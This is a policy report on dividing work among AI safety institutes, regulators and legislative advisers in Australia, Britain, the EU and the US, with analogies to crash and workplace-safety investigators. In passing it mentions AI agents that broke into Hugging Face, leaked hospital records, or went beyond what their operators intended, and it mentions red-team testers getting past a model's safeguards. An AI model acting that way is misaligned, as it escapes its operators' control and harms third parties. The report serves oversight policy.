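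Australia would face a further difficulty if ASD became the reporting point for AI. ASD's ACSC attaches "Limited Use" protection to information it shares. Companies might report more openly under that protection, but the new AI regulator could hardly use the reports for enforcement and would have to collect the evidence again. Parliament could require a short notice for the regulator and protect the detailed technical account, but companies would then have to file two reports.

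Appointing a lead regulator gives a company one authority to deal with. Under the GDPR, the lead is usually the regulator in the country where the company has its European headquarters, which is Ireland for much of the technology industry. The risk is that the lead regulator will be slow or lenient. In 2021 the Irish regulator proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. Other countries' authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board told the Irish regulator to reconsider, and the final fine was €225 million. A lead regulator works better when others can challenge it, so some overlap has to stay. In the hospital case, an AI regulator would be a poor choice to lead on notifying patients that a stranger has their psychiatric records.

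Under "deemed compliance", meeting one rule counts as meeting another. California's SB 53 lets a developer meet the state's reporting rule by following a federal one, if the state's emergency office finds the federal rule at least as strict. This is probably the best remedy for true duplicates, because it removes the second report but keeps the second law in place if the first disappears. It fails when the rules only look alike. If the hospital's report to ASD counted as its privacy notice, the hospital would file one less form, but its patients would never hear about the breach. The equivalence also has to be rechecked whenever either rule changes.

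Agencies can also agree to share information, so that a company reports once and officials forward the report. These agreements are quick to make because they need no new statute. But without a statute behind them, they can't override secrecy laws, and busy staff can neglect them without breaking any rule.

Regulators' forums make information sharing routine. DP-REG began in March 2022 and consists of the consumer, privacy, online safety and media regulators. It has working groups on technology, on codes and regulation, and on data, and its members have examined large language models together. Britain's older Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the competition, privacy, communications and financial regulators. In 2024 it began a pilot in which companies could get one informal, joint answer to a question that crossed the regulators' areas. These answers did not bind any regulator.

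These forums cover digital platforms well but other areas poorly. In the Australian hospital example, the OAIC belongs to DP-REG, but the other bodies that would receive a report (ASD, the My Health Record operator and the planned AI regulator) do not. The forums also have no power to settle disagreements between their members, so they can spot a conflict early but may have to leave ministers to resolve it.

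### What an institute could add

An institute can help most with definitions. In infrastructure law an "incident" means unauthorised access, in privacy law it means likely serious harm to a person, and in the planned AI law it could mean any misaligned behaviour. Its staff can't make these definitions the same, and shouldn't try, because the laws have different purposes. But they could write one technical description for use under all three laws, covering which model was involved, what the agent did, what access it had and whether anyone had instructed it. Australia could start from the OECD's 2025 common framework for reporting AI incidents, which has 29 criteria. A shared description would also make it possible to match the hospital's report of an unknown intruder with the developer's report of a wandering agent.

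Shared tests could save more work than shared forms. If the privacy, consumer and AI regulators all want to know how often an agent leaks data, one good test could give all three the figure. Each would still decide what the figure means under its own law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that officials said the institute would carry out the independent assessments in the planned law. That would put the institute in a good position to supply such a test.

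The institute's position would also make its advice hard to ignore, even when that advice was meant to be voluntary. Suppose the institute counts a leak whenever an agent drafts an email containing bank details, while an international standard counts one only when the agent sends the email. The same agent might leak in 12% of runs on the first measure and 4% on the second. The institute would then have created the kind of duplication it was supposed to find, because a developer that had designed its product to pass the international test would have to prepare for both.

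Australia's Guidance for AI Adoption replaced the Voluntary AI Safety Standard after about a year, turning ten "guardrails" into six practices. The two documents have much in common, but a company that had organised its paperwork around the guardrails had to work out how they fitted the new practices.

An institute can avoid most duplication and conflict with existing law by using an existing test where one is good enough and publishing a comparison where it isn't. A technical document can also reduce conflict. Texas's 2025 AI law gives companies a possible defence if they substantially follow a risk framework from NIST, the American institute's parent agency, so a company can use one framework in Texas and elsewhere. This depends on the framework remaining stable and reasonably neutral, because NIST's changes to it can now affect who wins a case in Texas.

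## Should the tester, the adviser and the regulator be separate bodies?

Testing and enforcement probably belong in separate bodies, but testers shouldn't have to depend on a company's goodwill to examine its models. Few governments, if any, have managed both. Britain has a separate testing institute with no legal right to examine models, while the European Union has that right but gives it to the office that also handles fines. Advising on legislation affects testers' access less than enforcement does, because a new law also applies to a company's rivals, whereas a fine hurts only that company.

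### Three designs

| | Institute beside existing regulators | Institute beside a new AI regulator | One body that tests and enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | United Kingdom | Australia's plan | The EU's AI Office |
| Access to models | Companies agree to it and can withdraw it | The regulator could order it, and the institute could do the testing | The body can demand it and fine a company that refuses |
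| Confidential findings | Stay with the institute and the company, unless their agreement allows more | Need a rule on what the regulator may see and use | Enforcement staff can use them |
| Advice on law | The institute informs ministers, and departments do the legal work | The institute can advise from tests, and the regulator from cases | The same organisation can propose changes to its own powers |

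Suppose testers examine a model a week before its release and get past its safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts. The company thinks the attacks were unrealistic and wants to release the model anyway.

In the British design, the testers can warn ministers, and both can try to persuade the company. If the company goes ahead anyway, an existing regulator may be able to act once a product breaks the law. With a new AI regulator, the testers could pass on their results and the regulator could order a delay. The company would then have a good reason to tell the testers as little as possible next time, unless the law specified what it had to share. A combined body could act fastest because it wouldn't have to pass results to another body. But the people who chose the attacks used in testing would work alongside the people who judge the company's objections to those attacks, and might even be the same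 people.

### Britain relies on agreement

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. Within about six months, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that some developers had not given the institute access. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused. The committee's May 2024 report, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, supported leaving AI to the regulators of each sector rather than creating a new one.

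Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would bring in a bill within a year. The bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers.

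These were two different promises. A statutory footing protects an institute from a minister who wants to close it or dislikes its findings, but doesn't by itself give its testers access to models. Binding agreements would have given them access, at least to the models of companies that had signed. Ministers kept neither promise. They postponed the bill in 2025, reportedly at first to stay close to the new American administration and later to prepare a broader bill.

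Coordination is the other weak point of the British design, since the institute can act on its findings only through others. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators were responsible for some AI harms but "no single body" coordinated them, so people could be harmed and have no way to get redress. The committee also thought developers could too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their models. It called for a new law and an oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The prime minister's reorganisation in July probably hasn't helped. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described it as scattering responsibility for technology policy across government.

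### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The summer's incidents made MPs less patient with voluntary arrangements. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A different committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, then opened a long-term inquiry. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a first session on 13 October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered them, followed by the institute and senior officials.

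The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The report calls the institute's work "invaluable" but lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety and makes recommendations on each. Four of the gaps bear directly on how to divide the work between bodies.

Britain has no statutory power to obtain a model. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, and that the institute's access and its ability to attract talented staff need protecting.

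No one is required to verify a company's claims about its own safety. Outsiders would want to check, for example, OpenAI's figure for how often Astra refuses jailbreak attempts. Access to the model alone might not be enough, because a tester could still lack the company's evidence about how it monitors users.

Developers have no general duty to report AI incidents. The committee also planned to assess whether the separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would help with this.

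Nobody in Britain has adequate powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a frontier model. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for releases that a company can't reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, so an order to stop is useful only if it comes before the release. For that to happen, somebody has to see the model early.

The committee wanted research to inform choices about acceptable risk, but it did not want testers to make them. It wrote that these choices "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It also recommended combining several measures, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention, and asked the government to explain how new laws would fit with existing ones.

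Governments normally have two months to reply to a committee, so this reply is due by about 18 January 2027. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a fairly clear indication of it in a BBC interview on 6 December. He rejected a new law on frontier AI and said that testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He worried that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the November report, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

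### The EU's AI Office tests and enforces

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which formally holds the powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission alone supervises developers of general-purpose models. It can go through four steps:

1. It can require documents and information from the developer.
2. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's software interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
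3. It can order the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore face a fine of €900 million. Refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model is itself grounds for a fine, whereas the institute in London can only ask companies for access.

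These enforcement powers have applied only since 2 August 2026. No fine was publicly known by early December, but one by then would have been very quick, because the Commission has to hear the company's side first. For the previous year the office relied mainly on cooperation with companies that had signed the voluntary code of practice. Signatories agreed to give the office a safety report on each of their riskiest models before release. They also agreed to use independent outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the act. It is too early to say whether the combined design works, though it has at least given companies a reason to prepare the evidence.

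In practice, the office is less unified than its formal structure suggests. In 2025 the Commission sought contractors to provide about €9 million of technical help with safety evaluations, including those covering cyber-attacks and loss of control. An enforcer that hires outside testers gets some of the benefit of a separate tester, though the contractors still work for the enforcer.

The Commission is also the adviser, since it proposes EU legislation. Its staff can learn from enforcing a rule and then propose a better one without having to persuade another department. But they also assess what powers they themselves should have. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, for example, gave the AI Office a larger supervisory role. That change was sensible, but an organisation will rarely conclude from its own experience that another body should have its job. The EU guards against this by requiring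 the Parliament and the member states' governments to agree to legislation.

### American bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

The United States has no statute on frontier models, but by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models*.

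Three proposals in Congress would give such control a legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The department already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the proposals would put the tester and the regulator under one secretary, though not necessarily in one body.

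| Proposal | What it would do | Likely effect on the existing center |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Require government approval before an advanced model is released | Much more testing, and little use for voluntary agreements on the models covered |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft; Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Place government evaluators inside companies, and make developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Competition for staff, unless the center supplies the evaluators |
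| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards | Probably the least change, with the center developing test methods |

The last column is a judgement about how the work would probably be divided. The MONITOR Act would change the center's position most. If the center ran the approval tests, a bad result could keep a product off the market, and companies would treat the testers as regulators. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does, so companies may be more used to this than the word "licensing" suggests.

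The SAFE AI Act would take the unusual step of placing evaluators inside companies, where they can see problems long before there is a finished model to hand over. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to share its staff's views, so they would need to rotate. The Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

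The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the first version, and Trahan was among the cosponsors. It would have required independent audits and incident reports, placed heavier duties on larger developers, and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

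Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department would be convenient but a little awkward. The department promotes American business, and the center's tasks include opposing burdensome foreign regulation. Congress has separated promotion from regulation before. In 1974 it decided to split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, largely because critics thought the commission favored promotion over regulation.

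None of these proposals is law, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Meanwhile, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. This is another design, in which companies choose and pay private testers. It avoids the shortage of government testers, but an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

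### Has fear of regulation kept models from testers?

British officials fear that the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to the Guardian, which Constantin cites in her article on Reynolds. The worry is reasonable in theory. A company that shares an unreleased model gets free expert help in finding weaknesses, but it also creates evidence that a government could use against it. If that risk outweighs the value of the help, the company will stop sharing.

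The refusals don't fit this theory very well. The first came in the months after the Bletchley summit, when British ministers were saying they were in no hurry to legislate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico in 2024 that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. In 2025, according to Time, Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, and by then ministers had postponed their bill.

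In September 2026, a White House request interrupted the institute's access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies released on 22 September. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), which cites Politico's reporting. A senior American official said that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly also counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing.

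The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In the meantime, British testers could presumably have used the public versions like any other customer, but they couldn't have warned of a problem before release or switched off a model's safeguards.

Fear of a British law was not among the stated reasons for these refusals, though companies may not give their real reasons. Events in 2024 came close to testing the theory. The new government announced in July that it would seek to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, and Kyle repeated the promise in November. In the same months, Anthropic gave the institute an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and OpenAI did the same with o1. The threat of legislation didn't stop either company. This is only moderately strong evidence,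 because the companies may have doubted that the bill would arrive, and the proposal was mostly to put into law what they had already agreed to do.

Companies also have much less to fear from a promise to legislate than from a regulator that can fine them. A company can do little to prevent a new law by withholding its model, because the government can test a rival's model and the refusal becomes an argument for making testing compulsory. Keeping quiet is much more useful for avoiding a fine. So the officials are probably right to worry more about a regulator than about advice on legislation.

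Reynolds worried that Britain could lose the models altogether, not just the institute's early access to them. Suppose British customers bring in 4% of a developer's revenue. Leaving the country would cost the company that 4% every year. Delaying a model's British release by two weeks for testing would cost at most about 0.15% of annual revenue (4% × 2/52), and less if customers wait. A narrow duty to provide access is therefore unlikely to drive a company out.

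Developers might respond differently to a broad law with large fines. Meta withheld a new model from Europe in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, although the dispute was mainly about privacy law. But the main developers still sell their models in the EU under a stricter law than anything Reynolds was asked about. The EU is a much larger market than Britain, so Britain can't assume that developers would do the same there.

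The stronger version of Reynolds's argument is about jurisdiction. The committee itself pointed out that American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. If British law had required access before sale in September, and the White House had still asked companies to wait, they would probably have delayed the British release, and British testers would have seen the models no sooner. The law would at least have prevented companies from selling a model in Britain that British testers had not been allowed to see, but it would not have stopped criminals from using the same model from abroad.

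### Legal access without a testing regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, argued in 2024 that voluntary testing was too weak because companies could decide what the testers saw and when, and could ignore what they found. It wanted statutory powers to obtain models and information and to block unsafe releases. It also wanted the testers to work closely with sector regulators, because the safety of a model depends on how people use it. If a hospital chatbot gives the wrong drug dose in 1% of answers, testers can measure that rate, but the medicines regulator knows much better how many patients the errors would harm.

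The argument about sector regulators is convincing whatever powers the testers have. The argument for access has become stronger since 2024, because it is hard to rely on an arrangement that a foreign government can suspend just by asking. The power to block a release is a harder question, because somebody should have it but there are good reasons not to give it to the testers.

Companies learn from the British institute's tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, which developers could then fix without any legal process. This probably works best when engineers on both sides can talk openly. A regulator's staff also have to be able to defend their findings in court, which favours established tests, but testers need new ones when models improve every few months.

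Testers can also be at fault. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to parliament, Narayan (2026) described cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, including some reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and "the AI Security Institute itself". Anyone who runs dangerous models needs an outside check, but a body that both tested and regulated would have to regulate its own laboratory.

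A tester can have compulsory access without becoming a regulator. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand wreckage, records and answers, but its job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates aviation. After a plane crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people, the police asked for the investigators' material. The High Court gave them film from the cockpit, but not the pilot's statements to the investigators or the results of the investigators' experiments.

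The comparison with air accident investigators is limited because they work after a crash, whereas AI testers hope to prevent harm. Testers who find a serious danger before a release can't keep it to themselves. A reasonable rule would require them to warn the regulator, but would stop the regulator from using voluntarily shared material as evidence for a fine. The regulator could still use its own powers to demand the same facts from the company. Australia's Limited Use protections for cyber incidents already work roughly this way.

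Separate bodies cost more, and they would compete for the small group of people who can test frontier models. A regulator with no such people would have to accept whatever the institute told it, so it would need at least enough technical staff to question the institute's results.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest sharing the work with private testing firms. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, and it could become the standard for these firms. The institute could then help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing bodies in other industries, could certify the firms that meet them. This would make the institute less dependent on early access but wouldn't replace it, because a private firm has no more right to see an unreleased model than the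 institute does.

Australian officials expect the institute to carry out the independent assessments for the planned regulator, but much of the arrangement is still undecided. The bill could let the regulator order access, assign the testing to the institute, and specify who receives which results. If it doesn't cover these points, the companies' lawyers will probably settle them in the access agreements.

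## Is advising on legislation a proper job for a technical body?

Advising on legislation is a proper job for an AI safety institute as long as it mostly reports facts and points out legal gaps. The case is weaker for setting out options and weakest for recommending one, because choosing a rule means deciding who should bear its burdens. Some advice from four older advisory bodies in the United States and Britain became law within weeks, while one recommendation took 42 years.

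### What testers notice first

Lawmakers tend to act on a new technology too early or too late. *Australia’s official plan for AI safety isn’t much more than a single dot point* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) explains this with an argument from the technology scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new, its rules are easy to change, but nobody can foresee which changes it needs. By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. A testing body can help lawmakers see the need a little earlier. If its staff find in March that a model can run a company's accounts for a week without supervision, the department in charge of company law can start considering its response before the first firm tries it in July.

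That only works if the testers see models early, and Australia's may not. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, pointed out in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Pearls and Irritations) that Britain's institute had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos model, while Australia had "no such opportunity".

An institute also looks across sectors. The medicines regulator deals with medical chatbots and the banking regulator with loan software, but the same model may be running both. Australians for AI Safety made this argument when it released its survey of experts, saying that general-purpose models create risks "no regulator can address alone". The rules are also scattered. Bello y Villarino and Fraser count at least 21 mandatory or near-mandatory state and federal policies on government use of AI alone. Coordinating all this is now mainly the job of the Office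 of AI, at least as the ACTU understood it in *Unions welcome PM’s AI intervention*. The institute's particular contribution would be to notice when several legal problems have one technical cause.

Testers are probably most useful when a legal definition has become outdated. Suppose an act relies on a computing threshold, as the EU's AI Act does, and developers then find that a smaller model gives much better answers if it can work on each problem for longer. The smaller model stays outside the act while its abilities overtake those of models inside it. A tester can measure this by giving the model one minute per problem and then ten hours, but a lawyer could not detect it by rereading the act.

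A definition can also be too narrow from the start. Chaney (2025), in *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute*, describes her private member's bill, which would ban people from downloading AI tools "specifically designed" for making sexual images of children. The institute, working with the police, could tell parliament whether offenders mostly use such tools or altered versions of ordinary image models. If they mostly use altered models, many offenders would not be covered by the ban.

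### Supporters who want different things

Almost everyone who commented on the institute's founding welcomed it. In *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute* (2025), the Australian Council of Trade Unions called it "a vital tool for all regulators" and expected it to hold developers to Australian law. The Business Council of Australia, the main lobby group for large companies, hoped for nearly the opposite. Its *National AI Plan an important step forward* said the institute could support safe adoption "without heavy-handed or duplicative regulation", and that the government should do a gap analysis before expanding workplace protections. Dudley-Nicholson's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* (2025) reported that a Microsoft Australia executive called independent expert advice critical to good AI rules.

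Chaney's position is somewhere in between. She wants the institute to help regulators enforce the law, and she thinks policymakers without expert advice might regulate too cautiously and "inadvertently crush a huge industry".

This agreement will probably last only until the institute recommends something. In 2025, Jobs and Skills Australia, a government body that studies the workforce, published a report on AI. In a joint statement on the Australian Industry Group's website, four business groups welcomed the report's approach to skills but rejected its first four recommendations, saying they would add layers of bureaucracy. The institute could expect a similar response if it told parliament to make AI developers liable for leaks.

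### Facts, values and law

The most serious objection is that testers have no special authority over values. In the case of the email agent that leaks bank details, suppose a compulsory test before sale would cost 200 developers $50,000 each and prevent 1,000 leaks a year, which is $10,000 per leak. An institute can estimate how many leaks the test would prevent, but it cannot determine by experiment whether $10,000 is a fair price for one customer's privacy, or whether developers, customers or taxpayers should pay it.

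This objection applies fully to recommendations and partly to options. The best reply is that advice can be conditional. The institute could say that if parliament wants to keep leaks below one in 1,000 runs, guidance for users won't be enough, but a filter on outgoing mail might be, which leaves the choice of goal to parliament. Ministers can also refuse a recommendation, so the decision remains theirs.

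Even test results depend partly on value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. A tester who sees three leaks in 1,000 runs faces this problem when deciding whether to call the agent "insecure". Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do about them. Jeffrey's approach suits an institute well, because the institute can publish the rate of 0.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 0.9%, without calling the agent insecure. But choosing to test for leaks rather than, say, bad advice to teenagers is still a value judgment.

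Testers also lack legal training, which matters for every kind of advice except reporting facts. Treasury's lawyers and economists found the doubtful wording in consumer law's defect rules by reading the statute, and a machine-learning engineer would probably have missed it. But an institute can ask a good legal question without being able to answer it. For example, it could usefully ask the Attorney-General's Department whether the Privacy Act obliges a developer to fix a weakness that only the developer can fix. If the Act already does, the question will have taken up only an afternoon of a government lawyer's time.

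A public mistake could do more damage. If the institute announced that privacy law doesn't apply to developers, the next developer the privacy regulator pursued would quote the announcement in its defence. A court wouldn't have to agree, but the regulator would have to explain why the government's own experts were wrong.

### What a frontier focus misses

A technical body will find gaps in the law on the risks it tests for, such as biological weapons. Chaney noted that institutes abroad concentrate on long-term risks, some of them catastrophic but unlikely. She thought that most present harm comes from ordinary AI tools already in use, and wanted the Australian institute to have a mandate to monitor both long-term risks and present harms, for example by checking whether chatbots were becoming involved in more suicides.

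The researcher Alexander Saeri and Greg Sadler, lead author on the experts' survey, wanted the institute to focus on frontier risks. In Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Sadler said that how Australia handles frontier AI would determine its prosperity. He has a good argument for this focus, which is that the online safety regulator already deals with harmful chatbots, whereas nobody else in the Australian government is set up to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

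A narrow focus is reasonable for testing but a problem for advice on law, because it affects which facts the institute collects and which legal gaps it notices. A minister who reads only its reports could easily conclude that everyday harms are under control. Australian regulators are supposed to report gaps to the institute, which would partly correct this if they do. The institute could also publish a list of what it hasn't tested. It shouldn't rank the country's legal gaps by importance, because it has studied only some of them closely.

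### Companies, ministers and frank advice

An institute that relies on companies to grant it access voluntarily has a reason not to annoy them. The companies also know more about their models and can hire the institute's best people. Weatherall notes that OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, enough to fund the Australian institute for more than 3,000 years.

Ministers can also distort an institute's advice. Australia's institute belongs to the same department as the National AI Centre, which encourages businesses to adopt AI. In the first half of 2026, Senator David Pocock asked at a Senate hearing why the government had appointed the institute's head, Kate Conroy, without a public announcement. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, said he had "no apprehensions" about his department's capacity to give him "frank and fearless advice", according to Dudley-Nicholson's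 *AI on a budget*. He added that the British and Canadian institutes were also set up inside departments. Fraser wants the institute to have more independence and a clearer relationship with the Office of AI. Chaney also wanted it to be independent, with no responsibility for promoting AI.

Ayres has a point, because officials often tell ministers unwelcome things in private, and a minister is more likely to read a note from a nearby official than a report from a distant agency. But outsiders, who need the most convincing, can't check whether that private advice is frank.

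Pressure affects all four kinds of advice, but it affects test results least because other testers can repeat a published test. An institute can also be biased towards alarming findings, because they help it argue for a bigger budget. Chaney herself cited Mythos as a reason to give the institute more money. Publishing the methods helps guard against exaggerating findings as well as withholding them.

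### A$29.8 million over four years

Different articles give different budgets for Australia's institute. Weatherall gives A$29.4 million over four years, while Fraser and Dudley-Nicholson both give A$29.9 million, as did Ayres when he released the National AI Plan. The correct figure is A$29.8 million. The Australian Government gave it in its mid-year budget update, along with A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The exact amounts appear in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Portfolio Additional Estimates Statements* (2026):

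- 2025–26: A$3.587 million
- 2026–27: A$10.526 million
- 2027–28: A$7.754 million
- 2028–29: A$7.981 million

These add up to A$29.848 million. If you round each year to one decimal place first, you get 29.9, which is probably where the higher figure came from. The budget papers don't support 29.4.

Under the estimates, funding falls by 26% in July 2027, around the time parliament may be debating the AI safety bill and the institute may have to prepare for compulsory assessments. The government may well add money, because the estimates date from before it planned the bill or the assessments.

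The table compares four institutes, with figures for the other three taken from Weatherall, Chaney and Dudley-Nicholson. The last column gives per-person figures based on approximate populations.

| Institute | Budget | Per year | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | A$7.5 million | 27 cents |
| Canada | About A$50 million over five years | A$10 million | 24 cents |
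| Singapore | About A$11 million a year | A$11 million | A$1.80 |
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year | About A$120 million | A$1.70 |

Britain spends 16 times as much as Australia in total. Australia's budget looks more generous per person, at slightly more than Canada's, but the total is the better measure because testing a model costs the same whatever the country's population. Chaney wants a budget of up to A$100 million a year. Weatherall reports that a much larger budget had strong support at the AI Safety Forum in Sydney, though that audience would be expected to favour one.

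The budget limits the institute's fact-finding more than its advice, because a few good lawyers cost far less than a serious testing programme. An institute with A$7.5 million a year could still explain other institutes' results to Australian departments reasonably well. It couldn't test every important model, cover everyday harms and also review the statute book.

### Crash investigators who must get an answer

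The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent more, but it can't make rules. The law, as published by GovInfo, the US government's publishing service, gives the transportation secretary 90 days to send "a formal written response" to a recommendation from the board. The secretary can accept the recommendation, accept part of it or refuse. According to PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations* (2026), the secretary must give a timetable when accepting and reasons when refusing.

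The board's record is good. The board has made over 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* (2026). In 2025 it closed 67 as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, a success rate of 88% among those two groups. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Rates that steady are probably running totals, so they are little help in judging any single year.

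The failures are serious, though. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* looked at the 1,396 recommendations the board had made to the aviation regulator since 2000. Nearly a quarter ended with unacceptable action or with a new recommendation after another crash.

How fast the government acts depends a lot on what the board asks for. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board made urgent recommendations in March, and the secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB. It issued 50 more when it finished its investigation in January 2026. Six months later Homendy (2026), the board's chair, said in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps. She called on Congress to act (WTOP, *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from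 Congress a year after deadly Reagan*, 2026). The secretary must respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days, but Congress has no duty to respond.

The board also takes the unusual approach of recommending what would prevent another accident and leaving the regulator to decide whether that is worth the cost. It said in 2008 that it did no formal studies of the costs and benefits of its recommendations, according to an archived NTSB page. This approach keeps the investigators within their expertise, and it helps explain why the regulator sometimes rejects a recommendation.

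Crash investigators have wreckage, flight recorders and a known number of deaths, whereas an AI institute often has to warn about something that hasn't happened. A secretary faces much less public anger for ignoring a forecast than for ignoring a crash. The NTSB is also far larger. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), it requested 445 staff and US$145 million, well over 20 times the Australian institute's annual budget.

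### The workplace institute that waited 42 years

Congress created two workplace safety bodies in 1970. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) researches hazards and recommends limits, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes and enforces the rules. Australia plans a similar arrangement for AI, with a technical institute and a separate regulator.

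In 1974 NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air for silica, a dust from cut stone and concrete that scars the lungs. OSHA adopted that limit in 2016. In 1972 NIOSH recommended a standard for working in the heat, and OSHA didn't propose one until 2024. These are extreme cases, but Congress's audit office found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard.

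OSHA's burden of proof and frequent lawsuits from companies were bigger obstacles than the advice. The agency has to show that a hazard is significant and that each affected industry can afford to comply. In 1989 it tried to save time by updating exposure limits for more than 400 substances at once, but a court threw out the whole package in 1992 because OSHA hadn't justified each limit individually. An AI institute could make its advice easier to use by including evidence on feasibility, such as how many developers already pass a proposed test.

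American mining law suggests that a duty to respond would not have prevented the delay. When NIOSH sends the mine safety regulator a recommended rule with supporting evidence, the regulator has 60 days to propose it, refer it to an advisory committee or publish reasons for refusing. Yet the regulator did not adopt the 50-microgram limit for silica until 2024, eight years after OSHA.

The comparison with AI is weakest on timing. Silica dust harms lungs in the same way now as it did in 1974, so NIOSH's advice was still right when OSHA finally took it. Advice about AI models could be useless after a year. An AI regulator would need the power to update technical requirements quickly. Otherwise, most of the institute's advice would take effect only after people had stopped using the models it covered.

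### The drugs adviser who lost his job

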